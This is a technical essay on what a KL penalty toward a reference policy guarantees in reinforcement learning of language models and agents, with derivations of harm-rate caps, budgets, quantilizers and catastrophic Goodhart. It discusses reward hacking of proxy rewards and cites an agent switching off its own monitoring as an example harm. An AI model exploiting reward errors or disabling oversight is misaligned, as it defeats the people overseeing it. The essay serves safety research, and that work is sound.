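# What a KL penalty secures when the reference policy is not human-like

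## How a KL penalty ties a policy to a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for each result, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that led to higher numbers. Designers can subtract a KL penalty from those numbers. The penalty grows as the system's behaviour departs from that of a second system, which the designers have chosen as a standard. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the statisticians who introduced the measure in 1951.) Developers commonly use such a penalty when they train a language model on human ratings, and many people credit it with part of the model's safety.

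A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model's actions are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. The *reward* is the number that training pushes up. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they optimise a *proxy reward*, such as a second network's prediction of how a human rater would judge an answer. A policy can score well on the proxy and still do badly at what the designers want. The KL penalty measures how far the policy being trained departs from a *reference policy*.

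### KL divergence

For a single choice among actions a, the KL divergence of a trained policy π from a reference policy π_ref is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ), summed over all actions a.

To calculate the KL divergence, we draw many actions from the trained policy, take the logarithm of each action's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

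Suppose the reference policy picks action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and training has moved the policy to an even split. The divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If training goes on until the policy always picks B, the divergence reaches ln(10), about 2.3 nats. In general, if the policy always picks an action that has probability p under the reference policy, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. This is 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 when p is one in a million, so the divergence only doubles although the action is a thousand times rarer. It becomes infinite only if the reference policy never picks the action.

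The order of the two policies matters. Averaging over the reference policy's actions instead of the trained policy's gives 0.37 nats for the same even split. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the version with the trained policy first the "reverse" KL and describes it as the usual choice for the penalty. The reverse KL is large when the trained policy often takes an action that the reference policy rarely takes. It stays small when the trained policy drops an action that was already uncommon, so a policy that always picks A has a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats.

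### The objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a complete response or episode drawn from π, r(y) is its reward, and β is the price of one nat in units of reward. A *KL budget* is a close relative that sets a hard limit on the divergence. When the limit binds, the best policy has the same form as under a penalty, with β at whatever value uses up the budget.

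That best policy can be written down exactly:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take everything the reference policy might do, multiply the probability of each item by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale. The optimum is the reference policy re-weighted by reward.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof that π_opt is the best policy. Writing out the divergence of any policy π from π_opt and rearranging yields J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π_opt). The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so no other policy does as well. The proof requires the reward to have an upper bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier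 and adds the condition that the reference policy must give some probability to everything the trained policy might do. Language models nearly always meet that condition in theory, since they give almost every token a non-zero probability, though the probability of a particular long answer can be extremely small.

For example, suppose B earns 2 more units of reward than A and has a probability of 10% under the reference policy. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 23% at β = 2, 45% at β = 1, and 86% at β = 0.5. As β grows without limit, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, it concentrates on the highest-reward behaviour that has nonzero probability under the reference policy.

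If two behaviours earn equal reward, the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the relative odds that the reference policy gave them, whatever the value of β. Dymetman works through a case with five possible outputs, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A checker awards 1 to the first three and 0 to the others. As β approaches zero, the optimal probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0, so the three correct outputs keep their original proportions. The reference policy still determines the relative odds when one behaviour is what the designers wanted and the other is a trick that earns the same proxy reward.

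Real training only approximates the optimal policy that the formula describes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, checked this on a small language model with a reward they knew exactly. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and re-weighting them. After two million training continuations, the trained policy earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. They could compare the two only at modest divergences, because larger ones required too many samples. Dymetman also argues that a network unable to represent π_opt will, as β falls, tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring outputs and lose the reference policy's variety.

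### From single steps to whole episodes

An agent acts many times in a row, and a language model emits hundreds or thousands of tokens. The divergence for a whole episode follows from the single-step version by the *chain rule*. The probability of an episode is a product. Each step contributes the policy's probability for the action taken, together with the environment's probability for what happened next. Dividing the trained policy's product by the reference policy's cancels the environment's factors, because the world responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. Averaging over episodes drawn from the trained policy then gives

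KL(episode) = E[ Σ KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ) ], summed over the steps t,

where s_t is the situation at step t. For a language model that situation is the prompt plus the text so far.

In practice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores the finished answer once, while the penalty is applied to each token as it is produced. To compute the penalty, subtract the reference policy's log-probability for the token from the trained policy's and multiply the difference by β. The difference is negative when the reference policy gave the token a higher probability than the trained policy did, but the average difference must be zero or more.

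Two features of the sum matter for safety. First, the total doesn't determine how the divergence is spread across the steps. Ten nats over a thousand-step episode could mean a barely perceptible 0.01 nats at every step, or perfect agreement at 999 steps and one step at which the trained policy is certain to take an action that the reference policy takes once in 22,000 times. Second, the average runs over the situations that the *trained* policy gets into. If training leads the agent somewhere the reference policy would hardly ever have gone, the penalty still compares the agent with whatever the reference policy does there, sensible or not.

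### How the penalty entered language-model training

Dymetman traces the objective to work in optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to neural networks that generate sequences in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They trained a network on existing melodies to predict the next note, froze a copy as the reference policy, and then trained a second copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obeying rules of music theory. They reasoned that nobody can fully trust a hand-written reward, and that the data contain information about good melodies that the rules leave out. Listeners found the resulting tunes more pleasing than the original network's. When applied to a network that generates strings encoding molecules, the same method raised the share of valid strings.

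Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text and to rewards learned from human judgements. Their reference policy was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained on web pages, which they trained further on books for some tasks. They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model had been trained, where its scores are reliable. In the tasks where raters judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the raters were not asked to judge. Without the penalty, the policy repeated the same few words throughout its continuations.

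A bug during that project revealed more about the penalty than most of the planned experiments did. It flipped the sign of the reward, which on its own would probably have produced gibberish. But it also flipped the sign of the KL term, so the model sought the lowest ratings while training still held it close to natural language. The instructions had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. This was one unplanned run without a control, but Ziegler and colleagues describe the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad", which is roughly what the re-weighting formula predicts. A reference policy built from web text can produce explicit passages as well as grammatical sentences, so staying close to it keeps the output grammatical without ruling out explicit text.

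Ouyang and colleagues, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), used the penalty to train InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Their reference policy was GPT-3, which had learned from a broad sample of internet text, after fine-tuning on demonstration answers written by hired contractors. Human writing therefore shaped the reference at both stages. They applied the penalty at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. According to Lambert, a KL penalty remains the most popular form of regularisation in this kind of training as of 2026, and the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, though it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. But Dymetman notes that some recent work on long chains of reasoning drops the penalty as needlessly conservative.

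In all these cases, the developers had a model trained on human data before reinforcement learning began, and it was the obvious choice of reference policy. The mathematics does not require the reference policy to be trained on human data.

### Fixed and moving reference policies

The same formula has two different effects, depending on whether the reference policy changes during training. If the reference is fixed, as in the language-model work above, the penalty limits where training can end up, because the optimum stays at the re-weighted reference however long training runs.

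Other algorithms measure the divergence from the policy as it stood one update earlier. The reference then moves with the policy, so the penalty limits only the size of each update. Jaques and colleagues note that their method differs in this way from the earlier Ψ-learning, which uses the previous iteration's policy as its reference to make cautious updates. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) has a related device called clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. Ziegler's and Ouyang's teams both trained their models with PPO, which restrained each update, and used a separate KL penalty to tie the policy to a fixed reference.

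Applying the closed-form solution repeatedly shows how little a moving reference restricts the destination. If every update is optimal relative to the policy before it, then after k updates

π_k(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β),

which is what a single update with a penalty k times weaker would have produced. Return to actions A and B with β = 2. Against a fixed reference, B settles at 23% and stays there. Against a moving one, B reaches 23% after the first update, 94% after the fifth and more than 99.9% after the tenth, although no single update costs more than about 0.12 nats. Small steps make training stable, and they may give an overseer time to notice a problem, but they set no limit on the total distance. Replacing the reference only now and then (a *reference reset*) falls somewhere between the two. Claims that a KL penalty keeps a language model safe rely on the fixed kind.

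### Agents that learn from experience

Two prominent researchers dispute the assumption that a human-like model will always be available as the reference. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning "predominantly from experience", meaning from the results of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Richard Sutton developed several of the basic algorithms of reinforcement learning. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* summarises their history of the field as three eras: simulation, which includes AlphaGo; human data, which began with GPT-3; and now experience.

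Silver has kept to this view. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, which rustj recounts in *The Shape of the Ask*, he held that dependence on human-generated data fundamentally limits large language models. He has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a seed round that the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026) puts at around one billion dollars. Investors evidently take the programme seriously, but the funding doesn't show that an agent has been trained, and "predominantly" leaves room for some human data at the start. The clearest precedent is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy.

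An agent trained from scratch in this way begins with random parameters and has no human-imitating policy in its history. Its designers could still penalise KL divergence from the randomly initialised network, from a uniform policy that gives every action the same probability, or from an earlier policy produced by reinforcement learning or self-play. Even the uniform choice has some precedent. Jaques and colleagues mention G-learning, an algorithm that penalises divergence from a uniform policy for the unrelated purpose of correcting over-optimistic estimates of an action's value. The objective, the closed-form solution and the chain rule apply unchanged to all of these references.

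The same KL penalty can lead to very different behavior depending on the reference policy. Suppose a policy chooses between an intended action and a harmful shortcut that earns 2 units more proxy reward. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of taking the shortcut by about 55. If the reference policy takes the shortcut one time in a million, the trained policy takes it about 55 times in a million. If the reference policy is equally likely to take either action, the trained policy takes the shortcut 98% of the time. The reward and β are the same in both cases, so some of the safety that people credit to the KL penalty may come from the reference policy.

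## What the penalty guarantees for any reference policy

For any reference policy, the KL penalty limits how far training can raise the probability of an event. These limits follow from the formulas alone, so they apply equally to a model of human text, a network with random parameters and a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The events that matter here are specified bad outcomes, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring. A policy's *harm rate* is the probability that it brings about such an outcome in one episode.

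### Events the reference policy never produces

An event with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability after training. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves zeros unchanged. A KL budget has the same effect, because giving the event any probability would make the divergence infinite.

Not every measure of distance has this property. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the alternatives to KL behave much worse. Its example is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. A limit of 0.01 on total variation would let the trained policy spend 1% of its time on an action that the reference policy never takes. The paper concludes that the result would be bad even if the reference policy copied a trustworthy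 person perfectly.

Neural networks rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero, though, and a uniform policy never does. Designers can create a zero by blocking an action in the reference policy, but they can usually block the same action in the trained policy too, without a penalty.

The same arithmetic also preserves behaviour the designers want to remove, because with a bounded reward the optimal policy gives some probability to anything the reference policy sometimes does. A reward that correctly marks a behaviour as bad can make it much rarer under a KL penalty, but can't remove it. With the checker that Dymetman analyses, for example, the optimal policy still produces some wrong answers at every β above zero.

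### A cap on the multiplier

Suppose that the reward for an episode always lies between a lowest value r_min and a highest value r_max, and call the difference R. Take any event E. Under the closed-form solution, its new probability is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over the episodes y in E, divided by Z. The sum is at most π_ref(E)·exp(r_max/β). Z is an average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's episodes, so it is at least exp(r_min/β). Dividing the two gives

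π_opt(E) ≤ π_ref(E) · exp(R/β).

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. If the reference policy has a harm rate of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), the optimal policy's harm rate is at most about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the reference policy's harm rate is 5%, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1,100, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

A slightly tighter version of the bound applies to the odds of harm, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Training can multiply these odds by at most exp(R/β), so a harm rate that starts at 5% can reach 99.9%. The cap is useful when the reference harm rate is well below about 1/22,000, but it permits almost any harm rate when the reference rate is well above that.

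The size of the KL penalty explains why rare harm stays rare. If an event has a one-in-a-trillion chance under the reference policy, making it certain incurs a penalty of 27.6 nats, or 2.76 units of reward at β = 0.1. The policy can gain at most 1 unit from the event, so the penalty outweighs the gain. For an event with a 5% chance, the penalty is only 0.3 units.

The factor depends only on the ratio R/β and is very sensitive to it. Halving β squares the factor. At β = 0.05 it is about 485 million, and the one-in-a-trillion harm could become a one-in-2,000 harm. R must cover all the reward an episode can bring. A language model that gets one score between 0 and 1 for each answer has R = 1. An agent that can earn up to 1 at each of 100 steps has R = 100, and at β = 0.1 the factor has 435 digits.

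The derivation assumes that the policy's choices alone determine the outcome, as they do when a language model writes text. Where the environment adds chance, the cap still holds for each decision, but the factors from several decisions can compound. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 half the time. If it fails, the agent may try it once more, and the second attempt always succeeds. Everything else gives 0. If the reference policy almost never takes the risky action, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies its probability by exp(5) at the first decision and by exp(10) at the second. A failed attempt followed by another attempt becomes exp(15), or about 3.3 million, times as likely, although no episode gives a total reward above 1.

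Finally, the cap applies to each episode separately, so an operator who runs 100 million episodes at a harm rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ should expect about two harmful ones.

### What a budget allows

A KL budget of D nats leaves the policy free to spend them anywhere. To find out how much harm that allows, sort all episodes into harmful and harmless. Let p be the reference policy's harm rate and x the trained policy's. Of all the policies with harm rate x, the cheapest keeps the reference policy's proportions within each group and changes only the split between the groups. Its divergence is

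d(x, p) = x · ln(x/p) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

If the reference policy has harm rate p, training within a KL budget of D can raise the harm rate to any x above p for which the *binary divergence* d(x, p) is at most D, but no higher.

With a budget of 10 nats and a reference harm rate of one in a million, the harm rate can rise to about 76%. At x = 0.763, the first term is 0.763 · ln(763,000), or 10.33, and the second is 0.237 · ln(0.237), or −0.34, for a total of 9.99. If the reference harm rate is one in a trillion, a million times lower, the limit falls only by about half, to about 39%, since x = 0.386 gives 10.30 − 0.30 = 10.00.

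This is because the reference policy's harm rate, p, enters the limit through its logarithm. When p is very small, the limit on the trained policy's harm rate is roughly D/ln(1/p), where D is the KL budget. With a budget of 10 nats, keeping the trained policy's harm rate under 1% would require p to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁷.

The table gives the highest harm rate that each kind of limit allows.

| Reference harm rate | Optimum under a penalty, R/β = 10 | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
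|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 56% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 16% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0000022% | 4.3% | 39% |

Even a KL budget of one nat limits very rare harm less tightly than the penalty in the second column. A penalty with a fixed β applies to every nat, so the policy makes an unlikely outcome more likely only if the added reward outweighs the added penalty. A budget allows divergence without penalty up to its limit, so if only the harmful outcome is rewarded, the policy will use the whole budget to make that outcome more likely.

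Cohen and colleagues write that KL regularisation keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. The second column supports this claim for a penalty with a high enough fixed β, but the claim fails by a wide margin for a budget of 10 nats. The distinction affects real training runs because, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target. Ziegler's team did this. Such a run has the guarantee of a budget, whatever its final β.

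A fixed β doesn't guarantee the cap for an imperfectly trained policy either. By the identity behind the closed-form solution, a policy whose objective is δ below the optimum has a divergence of δ/β from the optimal policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.01 gives a divergence of 0.1 nats. Putting this and the optimal policy's harm rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ into the binary divergence gives a possible harm rate of 0.8%. This is the worst case for that shortfall, and there is no particular reason for training errors to fall on the harmful event. But we can't conclude from a nearly flat reward curve that the harm rate is near the cap.

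### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a different kind of agent, the *quantilizer*, around the multiplier itself. As an example of the problem, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks everything the reference policy might do by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01 and ordinary traders as the reference, it would choose at random among the best 1% of ordinary trading strategies, weighted by how often traders use them.

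No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. So for any cost c that is never negative, including costs that nobody thought to put in the utility function,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the reference policy.

The penalised optimum satisfies the same inequality with exp(R/β) in place of 1/q. If ordinary traders cause crashes with an expected cost of one dollar per strategy, the 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 dollars. If they cause crashes all the time, the bound is too high to guarantee much.

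A quantilizer also shows that the number of nats is a poor guide to danger. Its divergence from the reference policy is ln(1/q), so q = 1/22,000 gives 10 nats, the same amount that allowed a one-in-a-trillion harm to reach 39% in the table. Under the quantilizer, the same harm stays below 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, because the quantilizer raises the probability of everything in the top fraction by the same factor and can't concentrate the increase on one rare event. The quantilizer also uses only the ranking of outcomes, so an absurdly high utility estimate moves an outcome to the top of the list but makes it no more likely than the other items in the top fraction.

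The guarantee still depends on the reference. *when to use quantilization* illustrates the assumption with a teacher who supplies both the demonstrations and the reward. The teacher may forget some failures when writing the reward function, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. According to the post, nobody can guarantee good performance without some assumption like this. It adds that quantilizing gives the best lower bound on the true value when everything missing from the reward is a cost.

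### Rewards without an upper limit

If R is infinite, the penalty's cap disappears, and how badly things go depends on how often the reference policy's behaviour gets extreme rewards. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, and *light-tailed* otherwise. For example, incomes and stock-market losses are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

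Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The construction raises the total probability of all episodes with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these episodes has a reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is about (c/t) · ln(1/P(t)) nats, where P(t) is the probability that the reward exceeds t under the reference policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises.

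For instance, let P(t) be 1/t³ and c be 10. With t = 1,000, the policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 1%. Its average reward rises by at least about 10, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000 and gains at least as much reward, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If P(t) fell exponentially, as exp(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of nearly 10 nats, however large t was.

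Kwa and colleagues divide the proxy reward into true utility and error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility isn't, the policies in the construction get unlimited proxy reward but no more true utility than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing useful. Since the divergence is tiny, the policy behaves almost exactly like the reference nearly all the time. In the second example, however, training made a rare event ten trillion times more likely, which may or may not be harmful depending on the event.

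The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, which could allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about runs with a fixed budget. They imagine a system with three settings: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits bring in most of the reward, the system can make them more extreme by letting ordinary quality fall. They present this as an informal argument.

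They also tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's scores for random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, and one of the plots hinted at a heavy tail. Whether the tail is heavy depends on both the reward model and the reference policy, so a reward model with light-tailed scores on a chat model's output might have heavy-tailed scores on random tokens.

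Sampling reveals little about extreme rewards, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The best string they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This result favors the penalty, but it comes from two models and an incomplete search. A finite set of possible strings must have a finite reward range, so the practical concern is whether the range is so large that exp(R/β) no longer rules anything out.

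Kwa and colleagues find that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper bound. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and point to earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which heavy optimisation of a learned reward made the true results worse. Without independence, the guarantee can fail even if the reward is right on average at every level of quality. If errors occur only among mediocre answers and are sometimes large, a system that keeps only the highest-scoring answers will end up with mediocre ones.

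Their analysis also covers keeping every answer above a reward threshold and sampling from those, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent, and some technical conditions hold, the average utility of the selected answers falls back to the reference policy's as the threshold rises. The quantilizer still limits harm when reward is unbounded, but it may no longer be useful.

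Designers can restore the penalty's cap by clipping the reward to a fixed range. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can make the reward a less accurate measure of the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a trading agent whose true profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If the designers clip its reward, the agent gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

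### Robustness to errors in the reward

Besides limiting how much training can change the policy, the penalty guarantees that if the designers get the reward somewhat wrong, the trained policy will also do reasonably well on the corrected reward. This result comes from a separate line of research, and its proofs don't require the reference policy to be human-like, or even sensible. That makes it the best argument against the view that only the reference policy matters.

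Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the penalty as a game. The agent picks a policy, and an imagined adversary then lowers the rewards of some actions and raises those of others. Write Δ(a) for the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, with negative values for increases. For a KL penalty, in the notation used here, the adversary may choose any changes that satisfy

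Σ π_ref(a) · exp(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1, summed over all actions a.

For every such change, the policy's expected reward after the change is at least E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref), which is the penalised objective. The proof applies the closed-form solution with Δ in place of the reward. For any policy, the average Δ minus β · KL(π‖π_ref) is at most β times the logarithm of the sum above. That sum is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero, and the change lowers the policy's expected reward by at most β · KL(π‖π_ref).

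This guarantee holds for any reference policy, but its condition depends on π_ref. If the reference policy takes an action with probability p, the adversary can lower that action's reward by less than β · ln(1/p), and only by raising other rewards. At β = 0.1, the limit is 2.76 for a one-in-a-trillion action and 0.30 for an action with a probability of 5%. The less often the reference policy takes an action, the larger the overestimate of its reward that the guarantee covers.

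In the earlier example, the harmful shortcut earns 2 units more proxy reward than the intended action, and β = 0.5. If the reference policy takes the shortcut once in a million times, the guarantee covers an overestimate of the shortcut's reward of up to 6.9 units. If it takes each action half the time, the limit is 0.35 units, which is too little to cover an error of 2 units. The guarantee remains true, but it covers average reward under modest errors, not a shortcut whose true value is far below its score.

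The adversary's most damaging choice is to lower each action's reward by β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)). This reduces the reward for actions that training made more common and increases it for those that training made rarer. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this in a small grid world, where an agent gets 5 for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes in reward, but it also lowers the guaranteed reward.

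*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a more general result that covers many penalties besides KL. The best policy under a penalty is also the best policy without one for some worst-case reward. An adversary chooses this reward from all bounded reward functions, but is penalized for departing from the original reward by an amount that depends on the policy's penalty. For soft actor-critic, the algorithm tested in the paper, this amount includes an average over a uniform distribution. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. With a finite number of actions, entropy equals the logarithm of that number minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy, so an entropy bonus is a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

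Their experiments are the best evidence that such a penalty can help without human data. They trained agents on two simulated control tasks, swinging a pendulum upright and making a two-legged robot run. They made poor states look better than they were by adding a noisy bonus to the reward wherever the true reward was low. When tested on the true reward, agents with a moderate entropy bonus beat agents with none on both tasks, but too large a bonus made the results worse. The uniform reference contained no knowledge of pendulums or running, so the improvement must have come from the penalty's pressure towards varied behaviour. The experiments measured average performance under a mild reward error, and neither task included a rare disaster, so they don't show whether a policy would avoid one.

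An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, leave that reference out of their condition on the changed rewards, so their result can look like the clearest case of safety from the penalty alone. The condition limits how far the adversary can lower the rewards, on average over the situations the policy visits. Brekelmans and colleagues argue that omitting the uniform reference causes odd results. The worst-case changes are then all increases in reward, and a stronger bonus can appear to make a policy less robust. When the uniform reference is included, the adversary can also lower rewards, and a stronger penalty gives more robustness, as expected.

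Eysenbach and Levine also cover changes in how the environment responds to actions. In one test, they trained agents to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without the bonus had learned a single route and almost always hit the obstacle. The agent trained with the bonus used many routes, some of which avoided it. The theorem for these changes requires training on a more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of the original reward and a term for how random the environment is. The set of changes it protects against grows with the policy's entropy, and Eysenbach and Levine report that robustness appears only with fairly large bonuses.

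*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) starts from the errors and works back to the penalty. It shows that planning for a specified set of uncertain rewards is equivalent to planning with a suitable penalty on the policy. A second penalty, on the estimated value of situations, protects against changes in how the world responds to actions. According to Brekelmans and colleagues, the set corresponding to a KL penalty limits each action's reward separately, using the log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference. This set therefore depends on the reference too, and it is smaller than the set they derive themselves.

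Eysenbach and Levine's earlier *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for every set of possible rewards, there is some training reward for which the entropy bonus yields the most robust policy. But the training reward in the proof is the logarithm of that policy's own action probabilities, so designers would need to know the most robust policy already to write the reward down.

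These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that a KL penalty's benefits come entirely from the reference policy. A KL penalty towards a uniform policy improved behaviour under a faulty reward, and the theorems explain why it can. But the reward errors that a KL penalty protects against always depend on the reference policy, whether that policy is explicit or an implicit uniform one. The protection also applies to expected reward, so a small chance of disaster has little effect unless the allowed changes to the reward include the disaster's harm.

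### The multiplier and the harm rate

The closed-form solution divides the optimal policy's odds of harm into two parts:

trained odds = reference odds × E_ref[exp(r/β) | harm] / E_ref[exp(r/β) | no harm].

The fraction on the right is the multiplier, which compares how well harmful and harmless episodes score on the proxy reward, averaged over what the reference policy does. It is above 1 if harmful episodes score better and below 1 if they score worse. For a reward with range R, the multiplier lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β), except that chance can cause compounding over several decisions. The designers set these limits by choosing R and β, and the limits are the same for every reference policy.

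The same limits apply to behaviour designers want. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, a multiplier of 22,000 lets the trained policy solve it at most about once in 45 million. Weakening the penalty enough to make that skill common would loosen the limit on every equally rare harm by the same factor. Designers therefore need a reference policy that already gives a fair amount of probability to useful behaviour and very little to harmful behaviour.

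Keeping the harm rate below one in a million with R/β = 10 requires a reference policy with a harm rate below about 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹, unless the reward is known to discourage the harm. This requirement applies to the reference policy itself, and a network trained to imitate careful people may have a higher harm rate than they do. A stronger penalty can bring the multiplier on the reference policy's harm rate closer to 1, but if the reward fails to discourage the harm, no choice of β brings the harm rate below the reference policy's.

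The claim to test against particular reference policies is therefore that the penalty limits how much training can multiply the reference policy's harm rate.

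## Human-imitating reference policies

Training under a KL penalty can raise the reference policy's harm rate by only a limited factor, so it makes sense to choose a reference whose harm rate is already low. People seldom cause disasters, so a policy that imitates them should seldom cause disasters either. Language-model developers who say the penalty keeps their models safe rely on this argument.

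Developers build a human-imitating policy by training a network to predict the next token in human text, or the next action in a record of human behaviour. The network learns grammar, facts, and that people answer questions, take turns in conversation and stop when they have finished. Few designers would think to put all of that into a reward. The network also learns how often people behave in different ways. If one helpdesk conversation in a million ends with the worker deleting the customer's account out of spite, a perfect imitator of helpdesk workers does the same at that rate.

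Text is an imperfect record of behaviour. Crime novels and news reports describe murders far more often than people commit them, and a network trained on them learns how often people write about murder. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that large language models reproduce the offensive, biased and dishonest content of their training data. Fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, moves the reference policy closer to the behaviour developers want.

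### The penalty as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each possibility before the evidence comes in, and multiplies each probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence. In the closed-form solution, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the measure of fit, and the optimal policy is the updated distribution. A smaller β gives the reward more weight as evidence.

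Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward, even if the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues call this "distribution collapse" and cite earlier work, on tasks from translation to code generation, in which text became less fluent, less varied and more repetitive. They also describe Generative Distributional Control, which gets comparable results by moving a model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward. They conclude that moving towards a good target distribution explains the success of training with a KL penalty better than reward maximisation does. Since the reference policy is a factor in the target, their argument supports the view that the contents of the reference matter.

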